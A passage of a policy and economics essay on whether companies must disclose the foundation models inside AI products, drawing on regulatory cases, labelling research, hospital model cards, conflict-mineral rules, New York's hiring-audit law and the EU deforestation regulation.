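The rules on sustainability labels don't help someone who wants to know which model is in a product. A seal such as "Trusted AI" isn't a sustainability label unless it promotes environmental or social qualities. The older European list of banned practices forbids sellers to display a quality mark without permission or to invent an endorsement, so a company that falsely displayed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would break the law. If the company designed its own badge instead, an authority would have to show that the badge misled people.

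American regulators have used general laws against false statements, and one of their cases closely resembles the problem of embedded models. Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took orders at drive-through windows. According to *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, every unit in commercial use from November 2021 to September 2022 ran on speech recognition that belonged to a supplier, Hi Auto. Presto called it "our technology" in documents for investors.

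Presto had mentioned Hi Auto in a January 2022 press release that described developing the system in partnership with the company. The SEC found that this reference didn't make clear how much Presto depended on its supplier, and that the phrase "our technology" gave the false impression that Presto owned the technology. So a true but incomplete disclosure may not correct a misleading impression.

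Presto then installed units with technology it had developed itself, but made another false claim to investors, that the product eliminated human order taking. The first version needed a person to enter every order, and Presto had hired people to do this, mostly in the Philippines and India. A later version still needed them about 70 percent of the time. In January 2023 an executive warned colleagues that Presto was advertising high accuracy while "AI is doing NONE of the work".

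Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid no penalty because of its poor finances and its cooperation, according to Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025), a law firm's account. The order is only a partial guide to what matters to customers, because the SEC considered what mattered to people buying shares. Investors obviously care who owns the technology in a company's main product, but a driver ordering a burger may not.

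Other cases concern what AI can do or what went into it. In 2024 the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 it charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $42 million, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when contractors did the work by hand.

The FTC, which acts for consumers, has brought similar cases. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it was as good as a human lawyer. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, but the FTC said independent tests found 53 percent. The case closest to one about provenance involved IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The company claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces. According to the FTC,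 it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

These companies all made claims that someone could check against records or a test, so they are easier to challenge than a company that calls its model "advanced" or doesn't say where the model came from.

### Proprietary, open and American

Suppose that Norwick, the invented maker of the hotel assistant ReplyDesk, calls its main model "proprietary". Norwick fine-tuned the model from Osprey-32B, whose weights anyone can download, but it keeps the new weights secret and may own the rights to its changes. A lawyer could defend the word because it is true of the fine-tuning, but it would probably mislead a hotel manager into thinking that Norwick had built the whole model.

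The label "our own model" has the same defect, but how serious it is depends on how much work the company did. Hi Auto's technology was in no sense Presto's own. Cursor says it supplied most of the computing behind Composer 2, so it has a better case for calling the result its model. Adding "built on Kimi K2.5" would still be safer.

"Trained from scratch" is more precise. A company that starts from another developer's weights can't truthfully use the phrase for the whole model, and an auditor with both sets of weights can often detect a false claim. Naver's Korean model had a borrowed vision encoder, so "from scratch" would have been true of most of the model but not all. The phrase could also be accurate for a model distilled from Qwen, and it would then wrongly reassure a customer worried about inherited political bias.

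"Open source" has a fairly settled meaning for ordinary software. Anyone may study, change and share the program for any purpose, and gets the source code needed to do so. An AI model's weights are more like a finished program than like source code, because they don't show what the developer trained the model on.

Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse examined more than 45 text and image generators in *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024). They graded each on 14 points, including training data, code, documentation and licence. Many models that their makers called open source were open-weight at best, and developers most often held back information about the training data. The researchers call this open-washing. A developer may have respectable reasons for secrecy, such as privacy or fear of lawsuits, but those reasons don't justify calling the model open source.

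The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires the developer to release the weights and the code, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer needn't release the data itself, which some critics consider too lenient. Meta's Llama models still don't meet the definition, partly because their licence requires very large companies to ask for permission. Airbnb told Reuters that the Chinese models it used were all open-source. Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights but not its training data, so "open-weight" would have been more accurate.

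The label "open source" has legal value in Europe because makers of open-source models are exempt from some of the AI Act's documentation duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model doesn't qualify for the exemption if its licence requires large users to get separate commercial terms. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 contains such a condition, so the model probably wouldn't qualify even if Moonshot called it open source.

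The best comparison for the label "American" is the FTC's standard for goods, which allows an unqualified "Made in USA" claim only if "all or virtually all" of the product was made in the United States. The FTC might not apply this standard to a model, but Composer 2 would have trouble meeting it because its base model is Chinese, even if Cursor did all of its own training in the United States. A qualified claim, such as "Trained in the US from a Chinese base model", should be safe.

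Ireland's Department of Enterprise advises businesses not to make a green claim about a whole product or business when it applies only to a certain aspect. The same advice would work for AI. By that test, Airbnb's statement that its AI runs "overwhelmingly" on American models is better than "our AI is American", because it indicates that some of the models are not American.

### Whether silence is deceptive

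In its launch announcement for Composer 2, Cursor credited its own "continued pretraining" and did not mention Kimi. Consumer law may forbid such an omission, depending on what else the seller said.

The FTC considers a statement or omission deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. That includes half-truths, where a seller says something but leaves out a fact needed to keep it from misleading. The FTC has been much more reluctant to treat pure silence as deceptive. In 1984 it ruled on International Harvester tractors that could spray hot fuel at anyone who opened the tank at the wrong moment. The company had known of the danger and hadn't adequately warned owners. The FTC found that this was not deceptive but was unfair, because people suffered serious burns they couldn't reasonably have avoided.

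A customer who never learned about a base model would find it hard to show a comparable injury. She might have one if the model wrote insecure code and somebody exploited it, but her complaint would be more about the flaw than the failure to name the model.

EU law is stricter about omissions. A seller misleads by omission if it leaves out important information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, and if that information would probably have changed the decision. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would move this rule into a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The Commission's list of new subjects includes manipulative design, influencer marketing and addictive features, but not the source of an AI model.

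Someone could argue that the omission is illegal because European law already forbids sellers to mislead people about a product's main characteristics, which include its composition and its geographical or commercial origin. A base model is arguably part of the composition, because it affects every answer. Sellers' behaviour is also evidence that the base model matters to customers. If VentureBeat is right that companies gain by hiding Chinese base models, those companies must expect some customers to care.

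Sellers can defend not naming the model inside a product on several grounds. Supermarkets sell biscuits under their own names without saying whose factory baked them, and few people feel deceived. Software has always contained other companies' components. A customer can try a coding assistant and judge its work directly, and she might learn less from knowing the base model than from using the product for a week. Companies also change models often, so a fact that seemed important in March may be out of date by May. And the law can't treat every fact that some customers would like to know as important, because no package could list them all.

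The seller has the better argument when it has made no claim about who built the model, at least in the United States. In Europe the result would turn on evidence about what average customers assume and whether they would have bought something else. Norwick's position gets worse as it says more:

| What Norwick tells customers about ReplyDesk | Probable legal position |
|---|---|
| "Answers your guests' questions" | Silence; hard to challenge in the US, arguable in the EU |
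| "Powered by Norwick-Chat 2" | Much the same, though the name suggests a model of Norwick's own |
| "Powered by our own AI" | A half-truth that could be deceptive |
| "An American model" | Probably misleading without mention of the Chinese base |
| "Trained from scratch by Norwick" | False |

The strength of a complaint also depends on who makes it. The EU's rules on unfair practices protect consumers, and Travalyst's *Vedder ECGT Guidance Document* (2024) notes that the 2024 directive likewise excludes dealings between businesses. The hotel that buys ReplyDesk would therefore have to rely on its contract or on other laws. Its guest is a consumer, but she is choosing a room, and it would be hard to persuade a court that she would have chosen another hotel had she known which model the chat assistant was built on. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant herself has a much stronger case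 than the hotel or its guest.

She could also ask the assistant. If the company has instructed it to deny having a Chinese base model, the denial is a false statement to a customer, and the company can no longer argue that it merely stayed silent. Instructing it to decline the question would be safer for the company, but she still wouldn't learn what the base model is.

Stricter rules on wording could therefore leave customers knowing less. If WKÖ is right about green claims, a company that fears a penalty for "our own model" will delete the phrase without replacing it. A shopper loses little when a vague "eco-friendly" disappears from a bottle of soap, but the customer who wanted to know about Kimi was already complaining that the company hadn't disclosed it.

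## How buyers respond to labels

A customer who can't find out which model a product uses might infer that the model is not well regarded. Norwick, the invented maker of the hotel assistant ReplyDesk, would presumably name its model on its website if customers admired that model. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out a version of this argument in 1981. In its pure form, the argument implies that disclosure laws are unnecessary, because buyers learn as much when sellers withhold information as when they disclose it.

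### Why silence should be bad news

Suppose that only sellers know how good their products are, that each can prove it to buyers for free, and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody discloses, every product sells for the price of an average one, so a seller with a better-than-average product gains by disclosing its quality. Once those sellers disclose, the average quality of the remaining products is lower, and the best of the remaining sellers now gains by disclosing too. This process, which economists call unraveling, continues until only the worst seller has no reason to disclose.

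Proof usually costs something, and then the process stops earlier. Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, meaning that every value is equally likely, and let disclosure cost *c*. If sellers below some cutoff *t* stay silent, their average quality is *t*/2, and buyers who understand this will pay *t*/2 for a silent product. A seller exactly at the cutoff earns the same either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

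If disclosure costs 0.1, sellers with quality above 0.2 end up disclosing. At first, silent sellers earn the overall average of 0.5, so only sellers above 0.6 disclose. The average among silent sellers then drops to 0.3, so those above 0.4 disclose too. The cutoff next falls to 0.3, then to 0.25, and continues toward 0.2.

Some buyers don't think this way. If a share *s* of them assume that a silent product is average, worth 0.5, and the price reflects both groups in proportion, the cutoff solves

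t − c = (1 − s)(t/2) + s/2, so t = (2c + s)/(1 + s).

With a cost of 0.1 and half of the buyers naive, the cutoff is 0.7/1.5, or about 0.47, so nearly half of all sellers stay silent. Their products are worth 0.23 on average but sell for 0.37 because naive buyers overvalue them.

| Cost of disclosing | Cutoff if no buyers are naive | Cutoff if half are naive | Cutoff if nine in ten are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
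| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The top row best matches the case of embedded models, since printing a model's name costs almost nothing. Even in that row, a third of sellers disclose nothing if half of the buyers are naive.

Real buyers do seem naive in this way. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021), by Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin, describes a laboratory game in which one player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it. The other player then guessed the number, and the first player earned more when the guess was higher. Players with low numbers often withheld them, and the guessers then guessed too high.

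The economist Alan Mathios studied supermarket sales of salad dressing before and after the United States made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, every low-fat dressing in his data already carried a label. Fat content varied a lot among the unlabelled dressings, so some sellers hadn't labelled theirs even though they were less fatty than others without labels. After the law took effect, the fattiest dressings lost market share, which suggests that some shoppers hadn't guessed how fatty they were.

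Industries also behave as if withholding information protects them. In 1998 the National Restaurant Association opposed a plan to make Los Angeles County restaurants post their hygiene grades, although under the pure theory all but the dirtiest kitchens should have wanted to post them without being required to. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) treats sellers' failure to disclose voluntarily as one of the main puzzles in the field.

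Several of the theory's other assumptions don't hold for embedded models. The theory assumes that sellers know the quality of their own products, but Norwick doesn't know the ancestry of Tern Mini, the small model it rents. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some sellers are ignorant, those with bad news can stay silent and buyers can't tell the two groups apart. The theory also assumes that buyers can trust what a seller discloses, but nobody audits sellers' claims about which model they use. Finally, buyers have to notice when a disclosure is missing, and in 2026 so few products name their models that leaving the name out is normal.

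The theory also assumes that buyers agree on what is better. Everyone prefers a clean kitchen to a dirty one, but they disagree about Chinese models. An American defence contractor would avoid one, while a start-up might choose it for the price. A European bank might worry more that Washington could order an American supplier to cut it off. A company that sells to all of them may do best by keeping quiet whichever model it uses, in which case buyers can learn very little from its silence.

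### Coffee, fish and restaurant kitchens

Shoppers respond to some labels. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, by Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, reports a test in 26 American grocery stores of the Fair Trade mark, which promises poor farmers a minimum price. In half the stores, the researchers put the mark on the bins of two popular coffees. In the other half, they used a label of the same size and colour that gave only the brand. After four weeks the stores swapped labels, so the researchers could compare each store under both labels.

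Sales of the two coffees were about 10 percent higher with the Fair Trade mark. The researchers then raised both prices by a dollar a pound and told shoppers on the label that the extra money supported Fair Trade:

| | French Roast | Coffee blend |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label at the usual price | about +8% | about +13% |
| Price increase | $11.99 to $12.99 | $10.99 to $11.99 |
| Effect of the increase on labelled sales | about +2% | a fall of more than 30% |

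French Roast drinkers seemed willing to pay for the label. In ordinary weeks, a price increase of that size would have cut sales by about a third. The estimate is imprecise, though, and the data are also consistent with a fall of about 13 percent. Buyers of the cheaper blend abandoned it about as readily as they would have without a label. In an earlier survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more per pound for Fair Trade. That seems true of the French Roast drinkers but not of the others. The stores were in areas of New England where about a quarter of people had graduate degrees, so the results may overstate how willing shoppers elsewhere are to pay for the label.

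A good mark on one product costs a shop little, since the customer still buys coffee, but a warning may lose it the sale. In *Are Consumers Color Blind?*, Hallstein and Villas-Boas studied an American supermarket chain that labelled its fresh seafood green for the most sustainable choice, yellow for caution and red for the worst. They compared sales in two stores with the labels to sales in eight nearby stores without them.

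In the final estimates, sales of fish with yellow labels, the middle rating, fell 34.9 percent, but sales of fish with green or red labels didn't change significantly. Perhaps people who wanted a particular red-labelled species already knew about its problems or had no good substitute. Only two stores had the labels, so local conditions could also explain part of the pattern. Total seafood sales fell 15.3 percent, a loss that would discourage most shops from posting warnings voluntarily.

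In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to post their hygiene grade, an A, B or C from county inspectors, in the window. Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that after that, inspection scores rose, customers began to spend more at restaurants with better grades, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent. For years this was the standard example of a label that worked. A grade card is hard to miss, and customers see it while they can still choose another restaurant.

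Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result in 2019 with more years of data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness, once they accounted for a salmonella outbreak. The outbreak had raised illness across southern California before the grades arrived, and when it ended, illness fell in neighbouring counties too. Ho had earlier questioned the grades, noting that nearly every restaurant in San Diego got an A. Higher scores after 1998 may mean cleaner kitchens, but inspectors may also have become reluctant to give a B that would hang in the window for months.

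These labels were all easy to see and understand, but palm oil's label is neither. Rosemary Ostfeld and colleagues surveyed 1,695 people in Britain for *Peeling back the label* (2019). About 77 percent had heard of palm oil, and 41 percent of those thought it was bad for the environment. But only 5 percent of all respondents recognized the RSPO label, compared with 82 percent for Fairtrade. A shopper who dislikes palm oil but doesn't know the label will probably look for "no palm oil", the claim that got Delhaize into court. Reminders may not help either, since signs pointing to sustainable seafood labels in Norwegian and German supermarkets mostly failed to change what customers bought.

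### Buyers who work for companies

So few shoppers recognize the label that their demand can't be the main reason the Dutch food industry buys 83.5 percent of its palm oil certified. Purchasing departments made that choice, and they have tonnage figures, contracts and the money to pay someone to read an audit report. They also buy enough to put pressure on a supplier, as Unilever, Mars and Kellogg did when they dropped the grower IOI in 2016.

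Retailers can also act on a label that their customers ignore. Shoppers in the supermarket study didn't significantly reduce their purchases of red-labelled fish, but in April 2012 the American chain Whole Foods stopped selling wild fish with a red rating, including Atlantic cod caught by trawlers. Boats could still sell their cod elsewhere, so the effect on fishing is uncertain.

Canned tuna is a better example of suppliers changing their methods. In April 1990 the three largest American canners promised to stop buying tuna from boats that set nets around dolphins, and introduced a "dolphin-safe" label. Hainmueller and colleagues cite sales data showing that tuna's share of the canned seafood and meat market then rose substantially. Customers may have rewarded the canners, but the canners' promise changed the boats' business, because boats that kept netting dolphins lost their biggest buyers.

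Shoppers mattered to the canners mostly as a threat. Nestlé faced a similar threat in March 2010, when Greenpeace released a video in which an office worker opens a Kit Kat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Nestlé quickly dropped the Indonesian group Sinar Mas as a direct supplier, and the following February Golden Agri-Resources, the group's palm oil company, adopted a forest conservation policy. Greenpeace had traced the supplier and told the public, and Nestlé had a famous brand to protect. Hardly anyone had learned about the palm oil from a Kit Kat wrapper. Even so, the policy didn't resolve every concern, and RSPO opened a complaint about Golden Agri-Resources in 2014.

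Investors' influence is harder to measure. Norway's sovereign wealth fund sold its shares in 23 palm oil companies in 2012 because it doubted that their business was sustainable, but other investors bought those shares. Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, promised in December 2013 to stop buying from growers who clear forest. Customers, campaigners and some shareholders had been pressing it to do so, and nobody can isolate the shareholders' influence. Investors may achieve more by keeping their shares and asking the company difficult questions than by selling.

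### Experiments with AI disclosure

People tend to trust someone less after learning from them that they used AI. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments for *The transparency dilemma* (2025), in settings such as grading, advertising and design. Students trusted a professor about 16 percent less if he disclosed that he had used AI to grade their work, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20 percent less if the designer disclosed using AI. Trust fell further, though, if someone else exposed the use of AI.

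A seller that expects to be found out should therefore disclose first. If exposure loses a seller twice as much trust as disclosure does, staying silent is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is below one half. Cursor probably thought the chance was low, since it had blocked the interception that revealed Kimi in its earlier model. Better tests of which model a product runs would raise the chance of exposure even if customers never used them, because journalists and competitors would.

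Lost trust doesn't always change what people do. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues gave about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policy. They told some participants that an AI had written the text, some that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about the author. Most people believed the label, but the arguments changed their minds by about the same amount in each group. Disclosure had a larger effect in a field experiment on sales calls. Xueming Luo and colleagues reported in 2019 that telling customers of a Chinese financial company at the start of a call that they were talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80 percent. Customers can hang up when they learn they are talking to a chatbot, whereas someone who has read an argument has already been influenced by it.

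These experiments compare AI with a human, so they don't quite address embedded models. ReplyDesk's users already know they are talking to software. Learning that the software started from Osprey-32B, a Chinese model, is less significant news and would probably have a smaller effect. Researchers have published much less on how a model's origin changes people's choices, so the best evidence may be what people did when a model's origin was already widely known.

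In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek made headlines around the world, nearly all of which mentioned China. On 27 January its chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Many people were only curious, and a free download isn't a lasting commitment, but the app's Chinese origin clearly didn't stop them from trying it. Institutions reacted differently, and within about two weeks Australia and Taiwan had banned DeepSeek from government use. Several American agencies and states soon did the same.

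Microsoft reached opposite decisions about two products with the DeepSeek name. Its president, Brad Smith, told a Senate committee in May 2025 that employees were not allowed to use DeepSeek's app because of where the data went and the risk of propaganda in the answers. But the company was selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud servers, and Smith said Microsoft had examined and modified the model. Microsoft's security staff treated the name as a reason to look further, and they could find out who ran the servers and test the model's answers. A member of the public who reads "DeepSeek" on a website has no way to do that.

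### Model cards in American hospitals

The fullest trial of compulsory AI labels for professional buyers has taken place in American hospitals. Their electronic health records often include predictive tools, such as an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), a federal agency that certifies such software, required developers to supply a "model card" with each tool. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the rule applied from January 2025 and covered 31 facts, including the tool's developer, funding, training data, performance and known risks. The list had no entry for the foundation model a tool was built on, so a hospital could have read a complete card without learning which one it was.

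ONC had estimated that hospitals informed by the cards would choose more accurate sepsis tools, which could save up to $3 billion over ten years. In December 2025, after less than a year of experience with the cards, it proposed to drop the requirement. It wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that any doctor, nurse or administrator had looked at, recorded or changed any of the 31 facts. It also had no evidence that the cards had led a hospital to remove a bad tool or test one on its own patients. Software developers had told the agency that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information.

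Those statements are weaker than they sound. Hospitals have no reason to announce that someone opened a model card, and the agency didn't report surveying them. The developers who said that clinicians ignored the cards also had to write them. The rule was never meant to reach everyone on a ward, either. When ONC adopted it, Healthcare Dive reported that developers had to open the information to "a limited set of identified users". The agency also had a political reason to act, because the president had ordered agencies in January 2025 to revise rules that might hold back American AI.

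Michael Craige, who runs the company Precoh, argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) that ONC was looking at the wrong readers. He says the cards were for purchasing officers, compliance staff and quality committees, who needed the same facts from every vendor to compare tools. Without the cards, each hospital must write its own questions for every product. This is plausible and fits what happened with palm oil. But Craige gives no example of a hospital that rejected or renegotiated a tool because of its card, so neither side has shown what effect the cards had.

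Other evidence suggests that hospitals, at least the better-equipped ones, can use such information. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals, taken before the rule applied. About 65 percent used predictive models, mostly from the company that supplied their record system. Of those, 61 percent said they had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients, and 44 percent said they had checked for bias. These figures are self-reported, but they describe the kind of testing that ONC had hoped the cards would encourage.

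In one such test, researchers at the University of Michigan's hospital compared sepsis alerts from Epic, the largest American maker of health-records software, with what later happened to patients. They reported in 2021 that the tool had missed 67 percent of sepsis cases and was much less accurate than Epic's own figures suggested. Epic revised the tool the following year and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. A card with Epic's figures would have given Michigan something to compare its results with, but the hospital still needed its own records and statisticians to produce those results.

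The California Attorney General (2026), who compared the model cards to a nutrition label in a letter about ONC's proposal, noted that the proposal would remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, which ONC finished on 26 October 2026, removes only 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still eliminates the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. The $1.55 billion is the expected saving from the whole rule, not just from the cards. Most of the rule, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after publication.

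A regulator that wants a label to last should therefore start measuring who reads it on the first day. ONC could have asked developers to count how often hospitals opened the cards, or asked a sample of purchasing officers whether a card had ever changed a decision. Its proposal mentions neither, and less than a year after the rule took effect, the lack of evidence became an argument for repeal.

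### Who could act on a model's name

A hotel guest asking the chat assistant about late checkout can do almost nothing with the name Osprey-32B, because she has already chosen the hotel. She could refuse to use the assistant, but Norwick would lose no money because the hotel pays the bill. The same is true of Airbnb's guests, who choose a room and get the assistant with it. The Jerusalem Post describes the US website plan as a "name and shame" approach, but for that to work, a journalist or campaigner would have to put public pressure on the company, as Greenpeace did with Nestlé.

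Programmers who pay for their own coding tools are an exception. The tool is the whole product, they can cancel within a month, and many of them know what Kimi is. They complained about Composer 2, and Cursor named the base model from the start when it released the next version. They got a disclosure rather than a different model, but disclosure may be all that most of them wanted.

The hotel's purchasing manager has the most practical use for the name. Suppose Norwick has 50 hotel chains as customers, each providing 2 percent of its revenue. If one chain says it will leave unless Norwick changes the base model or shows test results, Norwick has a reason to listen, and three such chains would be hard to refuse. A purchasing manager can ask before signing, when she still has other offers, and can write the answer into the contract. She can also ask her security staff what the name means, as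 Microsoft did.

Small hotels have none of these advantages. A family that runs a twelve-room hotel buys ReplyDesk with a credit card and accepts Norwick's standard terms. It could benefit from a large chain's questions if they led Norwick to change the product for everyone, but Norwick could just as easily give the chain its own version and leave its other customers on Osprey. Cloud companies and app stores can do more to help small buyers because they can set one condition for thousands of sellers, much as Whole Foods did for fish.

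Investors need to know how much of a company's work depends on a model and how long replacing it would take. An Airbnb shareholder wouldn't learn much from the name Qwen alone. DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one model would take an estimated six months. A shareholder would learn more about the risk from that estimate than from a list of all 25 model families, but a public notice that listed only names would leave it out.

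## Disclosure duties with legal consequences

A notice on a website has an effect only if readers react to it. A government can also impose a consequence itself, by keeping a product off the market, ending a contract or making the company pay for harm. Companies then have a stronger reason both to find out what is in their products and to hide it. Laws on minerals, hiring software, farm goods and defective products show how much the effect of disclosure depends on what happens afterward.

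### Minerals from eastern Congo

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long earned money from mines that produce tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, metals found in nearly every phone. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial law, was meant to cut off that income through disclosure. A company that reports to the SEC and needs any of the four metals for its products has to ask which country they came from. If it has reason to believe they may have come from Congo or one of its nine neighbours, it has to investigate its supply chain and publish a report.

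The law doesn't forbid anyone to buy from a mine that a militia controls. A company that truthfully reported doing so would have complied.

Companies filed the first reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, estimated that about two-thirds of the 1,321 companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the region. None could determine whether the minerals had financed armed groups. In a study of the same year's reports in the *Academy of Management Journal*, Yong Kim and Gerald Davis found that almost 80 percent of companies could not name the country of origin, and only 1 percent could say with certainty that their products were free of conflict minerals.

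A phone maker may be six or seven companies away from the mine, and a smelter mixes ore from many mines, much as a refinery mixes palm oil. Manufacturers therefore concentrated on the smelters, because there are only a few hundred. An industry programme audits the smelters, and manufacturers ask their suppliers which ones they use. AI supply chains narrow at a similar stage, because few companies train large models from scratch. A company that can't trace every step of fine-tuning and merging may still be able to name the base model.

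Researchers disagree about whether the law helped people in Congo. Dominic Parker and Bryan Vadheim found in 2017 that it increased the looting of civilians and shifted fighting towards gold mines. They think militias that lost income from taxing tin and tantalum mines turned to looting and to gold, which is easier to smuggle. Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt estimated in 2018 that battles rose by 44 percent and looting by 51 percent in territories with an average number of gold mines. Parker and two other colleagues reported in 2016 that infants in villages near the affected mines became much more likely to die, probably because their families lost the income that paid for health care.

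These estimates can't fully separate the law's effects from those of two concurrent events. Congo's president suspended mining in the eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, and many foreign buyers then stopped buying from the region. The Enough Project, a campaign group that had pushed for the law, reported in 2014 that armed groups had left about two-thirds of the tin, tantalum and tungsten mines it surveyed. This fits the other findings if the same groups moved to gold. GAO concluded in October 2024 that the SEC's rule had not reduced violence in Congo, and that violence had spread around small gold mines afterward.

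The buyers' retreat matters most for AI. When Congress asked companies to trace their minerals, many found it cheaper to avoid the whole region, which also hurt miners with no ties to militias. A company facing a notice about Chinese models could likewise drop all of them without examining any, and an official worried about insecure code would not learn which models produce it.

Enforcement was light from the start and weakened further in April 2017, when the SEC's staff said they would not recommend action against companies that filed only the basic inquiry and skipped the full investigation. The number of companies filing fell to about a thousand a year, compared with the 6,000 or so the SEC had originally expected. Nobody knows how many of the others had no duty to file and how many ignored that duty. In the first ten years the SEC brought no publicly known case over a missing or inadequate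 report, although a company that lied in its report could face an ordinary claim for misleading investors.

In 2014 a US federal appeals court struck down the requirement that some companies describe their products as not having been found "DRC conflict free". The majority held that the requirement violated companies' freedom of speech by making them accept moral blame for a war. A company could try the same argument against the proposed website notice on Chinese models. "This assistant uses Qwen" would be fairly easy to defend as a plain fact, but a notice suggesting that the product is unsafe would not.

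### Few audits on New York's websites

New York City's Local Law 144 attaches small fines to a disclosure duty for software. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs in the city has needed an independent bias audit of the tool, done within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. The employer has to post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The law allows an employer to keep using a tool that selects some groups much less often than others, although the published result could help someone sue under older laws against discrimination.

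For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for audit summaries and notices to candidates. The students found 18 summaries and 13 notices.

Many of the employers that posted no summary may still have complied with the law. It covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement, which the city defined narrowly. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the software's score no more weight than anything else, conclude that the law doesn't apply, and post nothing. Outsiders can't see how the recruiters use the score. If only 30 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, the 18 posted summaries would put compliance at 60 percent. If 200 did, it would be 9 percent. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because nobody can tell from a missing summary whether the employer broke the law or wasn't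 covered by it.

In a companion study, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors and other people who worked with the law. They blamed lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies considered their products exempt. The city's enforcement was also weak. New York State's comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement office had received only two complaints in two years. The office had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

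The website notice that the Trump administration considered would have the same gap. A company's blank page could mean that it uses no Chinese model, that it doesn't count a fine-tuned Chinese model as Chinese, that it doesn't know, or that it is breaking the rule. Officials could remove most of the ambiguity by requiring every company above a certain size to post an answer, even if the answer is "none". A blank page would then be a breach, and investigators could test whether a "none" was true. The extra cost would fall mostly on companies with nothing to declare.

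### Coordinates for every plot

EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2024), the consolidated text of the European Union's deforestation law, covers cattle, cocoa, coffee, palm oil, rubber, soy, wood and many products made from them. A company may sell these goods in the EU only if they come from land not deforested since the end of 2020, the producer obeyed the laws of its own country, and someone has filed a due diligence statement.

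The importer has to enter the location of every plot in an official EU database. The European Forest Institute's *Unpacking the geolocation requirements under the EU Deforestation Regulation* defines a plot as a single piece of land with an unbroken boundary, so a farmer with three separate fields has three plots. The importer can give one point of latitude and longitude for a plot of four hectares or less, but must give the outline of a larger plot unless the commodity is cattle. Before selling the goods, it also has to assess the risk that they don't comply with the regulation and reduce any risk that is more than negligible. The checks are simpler for goods from countries the EU has classed as low-risk, which don't include Indonesia or Malaysia.

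An RSPO certificate can help with the risk assessment, but the importer remains responsible. RSPO protects certain kinds of forest, while the EU's definition includes land where tree canopy covers as little as a tenth of the ground. A grower could therefore clear sparse, logged-over forest in 2022, satisfy an RSPO auditor and still fail the EU's test. The importer also has to account for a particular shipment, whereas a certificate covers how a plantation is run.

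Mass balance does not work here. The refinery that mixed 100 tonnes of certified oil with 900 tonnes of ordinary oil can't legally send any of the mixture to the EU if it doesn't know where the 900 tonnes came from, because every tonne may contain oil from a recently cleared plot. If it knows all the plots and they all pass, it can send all 1,000 tonnes, whether or not any of the oil is certified.

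The EU deforestation law had not taken effect by early December 2026. The EU had postponed it twice, most recently in an amendment published in December 2025. The European Commission's *La Comisión actualiza el alcance de los productos y las herramientas digitales* (2026) gives the starting date as 30 December 2026 for large and medium-sized companies, and for smaller companies already covered by an older timber law. For other micro and small companies, the date is 30 June 2027. At the end of October, Euronews' *EU deforestation law faces enforcement test before kicking-in* (2026) still gave 30 December as the starting date.

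The amendment also reduced the paperwork. According to the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments*, only the company that first puts the goods on the EU market has to file a full statement. Companies further down the chain keep the statement's reference number and records of whom they bought from and sold to. Very small growers in low-risk countries file one simplified declaration. A biscuit maker therefore doesn't have to map plantations, but an inspector can use the reference numbers to find whoever did.

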